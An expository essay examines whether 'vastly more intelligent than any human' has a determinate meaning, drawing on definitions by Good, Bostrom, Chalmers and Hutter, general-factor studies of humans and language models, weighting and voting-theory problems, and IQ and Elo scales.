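# Whether "intelligence vastly exceeding human intelligence" has a determinate meaning

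## What it means to call a mind vastly more intelligent

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more intelligent than any human. Most writing about it concerns artificial intelligence, but the idea also covers biological minds, such as a human brain greatly improved by drugs, genes or implants. Writers often explain that just as humans understand things no mouse or chimpanzee does, a superintelligence would understand things no human does. *Higher mind* is a convenient name for any mind, biological or artificial, that people claim surpasses humans in this way.

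Much of the debate about minds vastly more intelligent than any human concerns whether one will ever exist and what it would do. A prior question is whether the description has a determinate meaning. A claim is determinate if some fact makes it true or false, even if no one can discover that fact. "Twice as heavy as any human" is determinate when applied to a whale, but "twice as charming as any human" probably is not, even though some people are plainly more charming than others. "Vastly more intelligent than any human" could be like either.

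### Definitions

The best-known early definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good 1966). His argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends on the word "all". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The argument would not apply to a machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines.

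In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) required a superintelligence to be general and vastly better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". He loosened the requirement in his 2014 book of the same title, which defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Erler and Müller (2025) quote the passage at length in *AI as IA*, including Bostrom's remark that the definition leaves open whether such an intellect would have conscious experience.

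Good's "all" and Bostrom's "virtually all" can classify the same mind differently. A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) compares a hypothetical superintelligence with a human in twenty domains, and the superintelligence is better in seventeen. Good's definition excludes such a mind if any of the other three domains is an intellectual activity. Bostrom's 2014 definition presumably includes it, but the wording doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed or how to count domains. Someone who splits mathematics into ten domains and leaves poetry as one will get a different fraction for the same mind. Both definitions clearly exclude a mind that is brilliant only in a narrow area, such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could do nothing outside chess, and which Erler and Müller cite as an example of what Bostrom calls a domain-specific superintelligence.

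The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes levels of intelligence instead of listing domains. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter borrows these labels, but Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines AI++ as "incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans". Chalmers reserves "superintelligence" for AI++, while Hutter uses it for AI+. Two people can therefore agree that superintelligence is possible when one means a machine slightly more intelligent than any human and the other means a machine no human could understand.

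Hutter's gloss adds a condition about comprehensibility that Good and Bostrom leave out. Whether a mind is comprehensible depends on the observer as well as on the mind. A machine might beat every person at every task by methods that people could follow step by step, if they had the patience. Conversely, failing to understand something is poor evidence that it is intelligent. Hutter argues that a society of software minds would have motives to compress its information, for instance to save memory, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. To a human outside, such a society might look the same as static with no intelligence behind it.

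The meaning also depends on which humans are being compared. Good's "any man however clever" covers people one at a time, and a machine could far surpass each of them and still be outperformed by a research institute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses large groups of human experts as the standard. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An artificial superintelligence should reliably outperform that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

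The date is there because better tools make people more capable, which raises "human performance" over time. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence, give it the task and count the result as their own, so no machine would ever exceed them. Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that counts a system as superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They set this test aside, partly because it could be considerably harder to pass. A mind might pass Good's test and fail both of these, so "exceeds human intelligence" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what tools they have.

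### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster, as a close simulation of a human brain on very fast hardware would. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Companies and academic fields combine intellects in this way on a smaller scale. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The usual illustration is the difference between humans and other animals.

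*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms of superintelligence to a baker making a cake faster, making more cakes or making better ones. It also uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times faster. Ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. There is no obvious way to multiply quality by ten. Of the three forms, only speed has a ready unit of measurement, so it is the easiest one to use if "vastly" is to mean a number.

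Being faster may not make a mind more intelligent. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so that increasing speed alone does not increase intelligence. Hutter likewise distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. A simulation of a perfectly average person that runs a million times faster than the original is a superintelligence on Bostrom's classification but not even AI+ on Chalmers's.

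### "Intelligence", "exceeding" and "vastly"

The phrase "intelligence vastly exceeding human intelligence" has three parts, and each can fail while the others hold.

Some definitions of vastly superhuman intelligence depend on "intelligence" picking out a single property. Chalmers concedes that his AI+ and AI++ make sense only if there is such a thing as intelligence and it allows comparison between systems. The definitions from Good and Bostrom depend less on this assumption. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for a whole "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom, and Good requires only that the machine outperform humans in each activity. Similarly, a decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is the better athlete, however anyone weights the events and whether or not a single quantity of athletic ability explains the results. One mind *dominates*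 another if it is at least as good at everything compared and better at something. Later in his paper, Chalmers also drops the assumption of a general intelligence and rebuilds his argument on specific capacities, such as programming ability.

The meaning of "exceeding" is unclear when one mind is better than another at some things and worse at others. If one decathlete beats another in eight events and loses in two, their ranking depends on the points table, and there is no agreed points table for minds. People could agree completely on which capacities belong to intelligence and still have no way to rank two minds with different strengths. Bostrom's "virtually all" handles this by stipulating that a few losses do not count. That is reasonable for a mind that loses at three things out of twenty, but less so if one of the three is, say, the ability to tell when it is wrong.

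"Vastly" can lack a determinate meaning even when the order of minds by intelligence is settled, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show the gaps between runners. Chalmers grants that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. A mind that scores a hundred times the human score on one scale leads by only two points on a scale that records the base-ten logarithm of that score, though the order of minds is the same on both. His remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. "Far greater" then depends on intuition, which may be a reasonable basis but is a weaker one than a unit of intelligence would be.

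*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified. The objection applies to "vastly", and to "greatly" and "far" in the definitions above, because those words describe the size of a difference. It doesn't apply to "exceeds", since one can know that one mind is better than another at proving theorems without having a unit for measuring that ability.

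### Four charges against the phrase

People who distrust the phrase may have any of four complaints in mind, and the complaints need different evidence.

The harshest objection to the phrase "intelligence vastly exceeding human intelligence" is that it is meaningless, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly claims of "smarter than humans". "Tuesday is taller than Wednesday" is meaningless in roughly this way, because days have no height and so nothing would make the sentence true. A critic who makes this objection has to explain why an adult seems so plainly more intelligent than a newborn. The more serious version of the objection allows such comparisons between humans. Chalmers mentions the view that a notion of intelligence may apply to humans but not to arbitrary non-human systems. "Taller" applies to people and trees but not to days of the week, and "more intelligent" may similarly stop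 applying somewhere between humans and very strange machines.

Vagueness is a much milder defect. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but a man without a single hair is still bald. Similarly, a "vastly" more intelligent mind would be far from the border between human and superhuman intelligence, so the lack of a sharp line there is a poor objection to the phrase. Genewein and colleagues reason the same way. They treat intelligence as a continuum and set no exact thresholds, because they need only a significant difference between human level and superintelligence.

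The phrase might instead have a definite application to some pairs of minds but not others, as "healthier" does with people. There may be no fact about whether an athlete with bad asthma is healthier than an office worker with clear lungs and a weak heart. Measuring their lungs more exactly would not help, because the difficulty is how to weigh lungs against hearts. Both are still healthier than a patient in intensive care. If intelligence is like health, a critic who finds two minds that cannot be ranked has not shown that other pairs cannot be. A mind might still rank clearly above ours if its advantages were broad enough.

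Finally, the phrase might be meaningful but impossible for us to verify. Suppose two brothers died twenty thousand years ago and left no remains. Either one was taller than the other or they were the same height, but nobody will ever know which. Hutter similarly asks whether an intelligence explosion inside a computer has happened if nobody experiences it. If everything in the simulated world speeds up uniformly, its inhabitants may feel no change, and humans outside may see only noise. The example of the brothers suggests that a lack of witnesses does not settle the question. Concluding that the phrase is meaningless because nobody could check it requires the further premise that a sentence has no meaning unless someone could test it, and that premise would also make claims about the brothers' relative heights meaningless.

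How hard it is to verify that a mind is vastly more intelligent than ours depends on the definition. Chalmers, for the purposes of his argument, measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so performance tests bear on it, at least where people can recognise a good answer. For example, a proof can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. We would have fewer such ways to test Hutter's incomprehensible minds, so the definition that makes the strongest claim about higher minds is also the hardest to apply.

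### Meaning and possibility

None of these charges is about whether a higher mind could exist. A phrase can have a clear meaning even if it describes nothing. We understand "the largest prime number," for example, and Euclid's proof that there is no such number depends on that understanding.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) separates what it means for a machine to be vastly more intelligent from whether any such machine exists. It reads Good as requiring that a machine far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, and defines the set of all machines that meet this condition before asking whether the set has any members. The DeepMind report describes a mind that has an exact mathematical definition but cannot be built. *Universal AI*, the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, is defined as the agent with the highest possible score on a certain measure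 of general intelligence. It is incomputable, so no computer could run it, and real systems can only approximate it.

Genewein and colleagues note that current AI models are already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough for human-level general intelligence. This progress is evidence about what machines can do, but it does not settle how to count domains or how large a lead must be to qualify as vast.

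Some arguments against the possibility of minds more intelligent than humans depend on "more intelligent than humans" being meaningful. Chalmers considers an opponent who holds that humans are at a limit point, perhaps as intelligent as a system could be. He finds this implausible, but the position is coherent, and it presupposes that minds can be ranked by intelligence, with humans possibly at the top.

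## Whether intelligence is one quantity or many

Chalmers's imagined opponent, who thinks humans may already be at the top, accepts that minds can be ranked. Kevin Kelly denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He writes that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks most technical people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a superhuman machine far louder still. In response, he lists eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. If intelligence were one dimension, the eight would have a correct order, but he knows of no scientific evidence for one. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it is much less intelligent than a human in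 other ways.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue more carefully for a similar conclusion. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are a great many of both, intelligence in this sense has many dimensions. To get a single score, someone would have to sort tasks into types, weight each type, test the mind on all of them and combine the results. They think any such procedure would be arbitrary, since a mind might score 3.56 on one scoring model and very differently on another that is about as plausible.

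The argument common to both has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities that vary independently, so a mind's skill at one of them says little about its skill at the others.
2. No way of weighting these abilities against each other is better than all the rest.
3. Therefore no single ranking of minds by intelligence exists.

Kelly goes further and concludes that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more cautious. They grant that in a "perfectly reasonable sense" chess programs and self-driving cars have more limited capacities than people, and that people are less narrow on almost any plausible measure.

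### The general factor in humans

Among humans, the first premise is mostly false. People with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster reactions in simple mental tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give the average correlation between human cognitive tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the *positive manifold*. They summarise it with factor analysis, which gives each person a single number chosen to account for as much as possible of the variation in people's scores. This number, the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in human samples. It leaves the rest unexplained, so a person can be an excellent writer and still be unable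 to do algebra.

The general factor (*g*) describes a population. It is derived from correlations between test scores across many people who differ from one another, and these can't be calculated from one person's scores. If everyone on Earth had exactly the same abilities, there would be no general factor, though each person could still read and count. An individual can have a score on *g*, but it is a weighted sum of that person's test results, and the weights come from how people in the population differ. Those weights may not make sense for a mind from outside the population.

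*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates *psychometric g*, the statistical regularity in test scores, from *psychological g*, a supposed single capacity that explains it, such as neural efficiency. A superhuman mind could have more neural efficiency, if that is what explains *g*. But the correlations between test scores can also be explained without a single capacity. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory holds that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other grow during childhood. If Thomson was right, there may be no one thing for a superhuman mind to have more of, even though the correlations among humans would look much the same.

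### The general factor in AI systems

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) as the tests, and found that it is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on twelve tests. Every correlation was positive, the average was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts that share at 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds 79 per cent for 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks, and Krakauer finds 90 per cent for nineteen models on five. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates in *Benchmark correlations* that the typical correlation is 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories.

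These percentages are not strictly comparable. Short batteries inflate the general factor's share of the variance. With five tests, the largest component would account for at least a fifth even if the tests were unrelated. The tests are also rather alike. None of the twelve that Ilić and Gignac used measured spatial ability, which is partly why they decline to call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

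Much of the agreement also arises because newer and larger AI models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, in a group of children aged four to fourteen, every ability will correlate with every other because the older children are better at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in a large collection of benchmark results is probably a proxy for model size. When Krakauer subtracts the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the largest component falls from 90 to 77 per cent of the variance. Zhu makes a similar adjustment, and the first factor falls from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks share. A strong general factor therefore remains even when AI models are compared with others of the same age.

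There may be smaller factors besides the general one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component and a much smaller second one of borderline significance. The post names the second after Anthropic's Claude models and describes it as roughly "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and also bad at maths. Zhu's two tests for extra factors give conflicting results. A standard rule for counting factors keeps only one. The other test measures how well the factors predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Three factors do slightly better than one with linear prediction methods, but slightly worse with methods based on decision trees.

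Krakauer sees stronger signs of specialisation. After he removes the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. The average is weak evidence for that, because we would expect about −0.25 even if the models made no trade-offs. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to his general factor, so once he has removed it, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive score on one benchmark must be offset elsewhere.

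### Humans and AI systems on one scale

A general factor among humans and another among language models do not imply a general factor across both. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested for one in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Epoch AI's Capabilities Index condenses many benchmark scores into one number per model, and the Lab added nine grades of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. A single number for each model and each human grade could not fit all the scores. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

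The Lab therefore replaced the single number with four abilities. At the end of August 2026, the best models ranked above every grade of human on scientific knowledge and about level with a skilled generalist on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles they were probably above the average person and below the experts. The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the newest models. The exact placings are uncertain because the Lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. It got a stable answer only after building in assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything, and even then four of its ten runs placed the humans differently. The mismatch between puzzles and science questions does not depend on those assumptions or on the choice of run, because it is visible in the raw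 scores.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use *strange intelligence* for a combination of superhuman and subhuman abilities. Even within one domain, a strange intelligence can combine striking insight with mistakes that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses *savant system* for an AI with at least one superhuman ability and other abilities below the normal human level. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, and argues that AI need not become humanlike on the way to superintelligence. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses *savant* more narrowly, for software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator.

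The first premise is thus wrong about comparisons among people and among language models. It is much closer to the truth about comparisons between different kinds of mind, which claims about higher minds usually involve.

### Weighting the abilities

The second premise is harder to fault. Calculating the general factor gives every test a weight, but the weights reflect which scores vary together in a sample and don't measure how much each ability matters. They also change with the choice of tests. In Krakauer's data, the programming benchmark HumanEval has about the same weight as the other tests in a battery of five, but less than half their weight in a battery of six. A battery with ten algebra tests and one test of social understanding would produce a general factor that mostly measured algebra.

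A purpose can determine how much weight each ability gets. For example, an employer who needs a translator has good reason to put languages first. But "more intelligent than any human" doesn't specify a purpose by itself, and people with different purposes will weight the abilities differently without being mistaken.

Still, even if no weighting is best, some are worse than others. A score that gave 99 per cent of the weight to spelling would not be a measure of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that for any plausible model there is another that is *approximately as plausible* and disagrees with it, so they assume that some models are not plausible. Even if the second premise is true, then, there is a range of reasonable weightings, and the question is what happens when they agree.

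### Dominance and agreement

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. In its baseball example, a center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at the position than the blogger because they are far better at each of these skills.

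A commenter under the post objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder but not those of intelligence. The objection is fair, because dominance requires a list of abilities and a way to tell who is better at each, though it doesn't require weighting the abilities.

A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose there are only three abilities, and a human and two machines have these scores:

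| | Mathematics | Language | Noticing its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine X | 90 | 95 | 30 |
| Machine Y | 200 | 180 | 60 |

Y dominates both the human and X, so it scores higher under every weighting that counts all three abilities positively. X is better than the human at mathematics and language but worse at noticing errors. Let *w* be the weight on noticing errors, and let mathematics and language share the rest equally. The human's weighted score is always 50, and X's is 92.5 × (1 − *w*) + 30 × *w*, so the human beats X only if noticing errors gets more than 68 per cent of the total weight.

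If no reasonable weighting goes that high, X exceeds the human even though it doesn't dominate. If some reasonable weightings do and others don't, there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall, although there is a fact about each ability. "Exceeds" is determinate where all reasonable weightings agree and indeterminate elsewhere. The word "reasonable" is vague, so some machines will be on the border between the two cases, though Y is far from it.

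Weighted sums let a great strength make up for a weakness, and not everyone will accept that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention scoring rules on which enough incompetence at an important task keeps the total low, however good the mind is at something else. An extreme version would score each mind by its worst ability. X would get 30 and lose to the human's 50, however high its mathematics score, while Y would win with 60. Someone who thinks such rules are reasonable will find fewer determinate comparisons than someone who accepts only weighted sums, but both will agree that Y beats the human.

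For this reason, "meaningless" does not follow from the premises. They support only the conclusion that minds have no *complete* ranking, one that puts every pair in order or declares a tie. They are compatible with a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and not others. Kelly relies on a comparison of this kind when he predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Since that prediction could turn out true or false, the claim it denies must be meaningful.

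Kelly's reason for the prediction is the engineer's maxim that nothing can be optimal in every dimension. Even if the maxim holds for minds, it does not rule out dominance over humans. A modern car compromises between speed, safety and fuel consumption but still beats a 1910 car on all three. To show that nothing could dominate us, he would need evidence that human minds have already reached the point where any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, for machines as well as for brains.

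The blogger Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" on different grounds. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten, he describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims about lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and grip, which are probably all true or all false. If Tyson boxes better than Arnold Schwarzenegger but lifts less, there may be no answer to which of them is stronger. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but he and Beethoven may not be comparable. Alexander adds that if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip or with winning fights, people could fairly drop the word "strength". He thinks "intelligence" is worth keeping because the abilities it covers do correlate. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of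 the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between grip strength in a person's two hands.

The more closely abilities correlate, the more often one mind beats another at all of them. If two people chosen at random are compared on ten independent abilities, one person will win all ten in about 1 pair out of 512. If every two abilities correlate at 0.5, roughly the human figure, and scores follow the usual bell curve, this happens in 2 pairs out of 11. In most pairs, each person still wins at something, but one person wins at everything often enough for "more intelligent" to be a useful expression.

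The calculation applies to pairs from a single population, and Alexander's examples of strength are all human. The correlations can be much weaker between a human and a machine, as the puzzles and science questions suggest, so one should less often beat the other at every ability. Alexander expects a large enough AI to be smarter than humans in many ways but perhaps not all, and notes that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way either. If that is right, strict dominance is too demanding a standard for "exceeds", and agreement between reasonable weightings of the abilities is a better one.

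Neither standard defines a moment when machines overtake people. The Princeton post predicts that machines will surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions. On the account given here, the claim that a machine exceeds human intelligence would be false at first, then there would be no fact of the matter, and perhaps later it would be true.

### Why weights need comparable units

The 68 per cent in the example depends on the unstated assumption that a point of mathematics is the same size as a point of noticing errors. Suppose someone records the third ability on a scale with ten times as many points, so that the human scores 500 and X scores 300. Neither mind has changed, but X now wins only if noticing errors gets less than about 17.5 per cent of the weight. With equal weights of one third, X beats the human on the old scale by about 72 to 50 and loses on the new one by about 162 to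 200. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how many points of one ability are worth a point of another. Y beats the human on both scales, because dominance depends only on who is ahead in each column.

Real tests have this problem. Some of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are scored by the percentage of correct answers, one includes a penalty for invented facts, and one uses a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons, like a chess player's. To analyse them together, he rescales each one so that its average is zero and its spread is one. The benchmarks then share a unit, but its size depends on how much the models in the sample differ. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a lead of 20 points counts as two units. In a more varied sample, where scores vary by 40, the same lead counts as half a unit. So a reasonable person could accept a set of weights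 and still be unsure how to apply it to a mind outside the sample.

One response is to give up on units and use only the order of minds on each ability. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting shows what this costs. Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2024), apply the theory of voting to words whose application depends on several dimensions, with each dimension in the place of a voter. For intelligence, mathematics would "vote" for whichever mind is better at mathematics. Majority rule seems a natural way to combine the votes, but it can go in a circle:

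| Ability | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Language | B | C | A |
| Planning | C | A | B |

Suppose mind A beats mind B on mathematics and planning, B beats mind C on mathematics and language, and C beats A on language and planning. If the mind that does better on two of the three abilities is the more intelligent one, then A is more intelligent than B, B than C, and C than A, so the three cannot be ranked.

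Arrow's theorem extends the problem beyond majority rule. Suppose a rule uses only the order of minds on each ability, and produces a complete and consistent overall ranking of three or more minds whatever those orders are. Suppose also that it ranks one mind above another whenever the first is better at every ability, and that its ranking of any two minds depends only on how those two compare on each ability. Then a single ability, such as mathematics, must settle the overall order of any two minds that differ in it, however they compare on the others. Anyone who thinks intelligence has several dimensions has to drop one of the other conditions.

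Completeness is the easiest condition to drop. A ranking that puts one mind above another only when the first dominates the second satisfies all the remaining conditions, but leaves A, B and C unranked. We could also use more information than the order. If each ability had a true zero, so that "twice as good" made sense for it, we could multiply the scores instead of adding them. The product is 125,000 for the human and 256,500 for X, and recording one ability in units a tenth of the size multiplies both by ten and leaves X ahead. Whether any mental ability has a true zero is a separate question, and multiplication still gives each ability a weight that someone has to justify.

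The abilities may also differ in the kind of scale they allow. Perhaps memory has a natural unit, such as the number of items recalled, while for insight we can only say who has more. Hedden and Jacob Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), discuss an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya for such mixed cases, which seems to rule out an overall comparison. They argue that this problem comes from too strict a view of what measurement permits, and that a more flexible view leaves several ways to combine the dimensions. If they are right, an overall ranking of minds is mathematically possible, but the mathematics doesn't determine which ranking to use.

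### What counts as a domain

Dominance avoids weights and units but still needs a list of abilities, as does Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest". A long enough list will defeat almost any claim to dominance. Alexander points out that "strength" covers endlessly many possible contests, including who could lift an alligator faster while standing on one foot in the Ozark Mountains. Mental tasks are just as numerous, and a given human will surely do some of them better than a given machine, perhaps guessing what her own sister will say next. A very coarse list makes dominance too easy to claim. If "vision" is one domain, a program that recognises objects better than people do dominates it, even if the program occasionally mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss this type of error, comparing it to human optical illusions, and don't regard it as proof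 that a system lacks general intelligence.

Factor analysis could keep people from padding the list of domains by counting tests that rise and fall together as one, but it gives no stable number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same underlying thing, in which case a machine that beats humans on ten of them may have won in only one domain. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities below the general factor in their language models and found one. Zhu cites two other studies, which found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60, and notes that the count depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data. The policy lab that added humans to the models' scale settled on four abilities partly because its analysis gave inconsistent answers with three. The count matters because "virtually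 all" domains presumably means all of them if there are four, but might mean seventeen if there are twenty.

The words "of interest" narrow the list but make it relative to someone's interests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that judging general intelligence by the tasks and environments humans favour is anthropocentric. People can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and our tests arguably leave out what dolphins do best. This is a good reason not to treat a human list as the measure of intelligence as such, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that some mind exceeds ours in the domains that interest us. "Poisonous" is also relative to a species, yet it is a fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, though harmless to most people.

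## Which scales could support the word "vastly"

If one mind ranks above another under every reasonable weighting of abilities, that ranking is enough to call the first mind "more intelligent". Calling it "vastly more intelligent" is also a claim about the size of the gap, which requires a scale on which gaps have definite sizes.

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an *ordinal scale*, only the order is meaningful. Geologists use one, the Mohs scale, to rank minerals by which scratches which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. Other tests show that diamond's lead over corundum is much larger than corundum's lead over topaz, though each is one step on the Mohs scale. The numbers 8, 9 and 400 would record the scratch tests equally well.

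An *interval scale* also fixes the sizes of differences. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios don't stay the same, because 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C. A *ratio scale* has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity. Mass has one, so a 70-tonne whale weighs a thousand times as much as a 70-kilogram person in any unit.

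An interval scale is enough for "vastly", though "a thousand times more intelligent than any human" would need a ratio scale. The surface of the sun, at about 5,500 °C, is vastly hotter than a summer's day, and we can know this without knowing about absolute zero. The gap is vast compared with another gap, such as the range of temperatures that weather produces. Chalmers's definition of AI++ likewise compares a machine's lead over the best human with that human's lead over a mouse.

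### IQ

IQ, the most familiar measure of intelligence, is a rank within a human population, although it looks like an interval scale. Test-makers give a test to a large sample, rank the results and assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than about 84 per cent of people gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98 per cent gets 130. The bell shape comes from this procedure, so the equal steps from 100 to 115 to 130 are a convention and don't show that the differences in intelligence are equal.

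An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it cannot distinguish levels of intelligence above the highest-ranked human. An IQ of 160 means about one person in 32,000, and an IQ of 200 about one in 76 billion. The top-ranked person among the eight billion now alive would have an IQ of around 195. Demographers estimate that roughly 117 billion people have ever been born, so an IQ of 200 would belong to the top one or two in history if the bell curve holds that far out, which no sample is large enough to show.

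In his 2014 book, Bostrom supposes that we could somehow establish that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. If IQ is read as a rank, one person in a number with about 39,000 digits would score that high. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Bostrom concludes, "We would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." It might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, because a bundle of special-purpose programs could solve typical test questions superhumanly well and do little else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise hold that an excellent IQ-test result doesn't justify assumptions about abilities outside the test.

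An older definition of IQ doesn't use ranks. It divides a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplies by 100, so a six-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old has an IQ of 200. That number has a clear meaning, but a ten-year-old with an IQ of 6,455 would have a mental age of about 645, and there are no people of that age to compare the child with.

Human IQ scores are useful mainly because researchers know what they correlate with. As Bostrom notes, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs. Those correlations come from humans and may not hold for anything else. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent whose score rises from 50 to 55, which looks small on the human scale but might be a significant improvement for an AI, because scores among AI agents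 may be distributed differently. *Superintelligence 5* notes that even for a practical task such as finding a fact on the internet, it isn't obvious how speed would change with IQ.

### Chess ratings

Chess has a scale that continues past the best human. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points that each player will take, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. If one player is *d* points ahead, that player's expected score per game is

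1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, which is ten times the opponent's. A lead of 800 raises the expected score to 0.99, a hundred times the opponent's, and a lead of 1,200 raises it to 0.999, a thousand times the opponent's.

Elo ratings can be tested in a way that IQ scores can't. If A takes ten points for every one that B takes in their games, and B does the same against C, then A should take about a hundred for every one that C takes. Where such predictions hold, a 400-point gap means the same ten-to-one ratio between two beginners as between two champions, with no need to compare the players with the general population.

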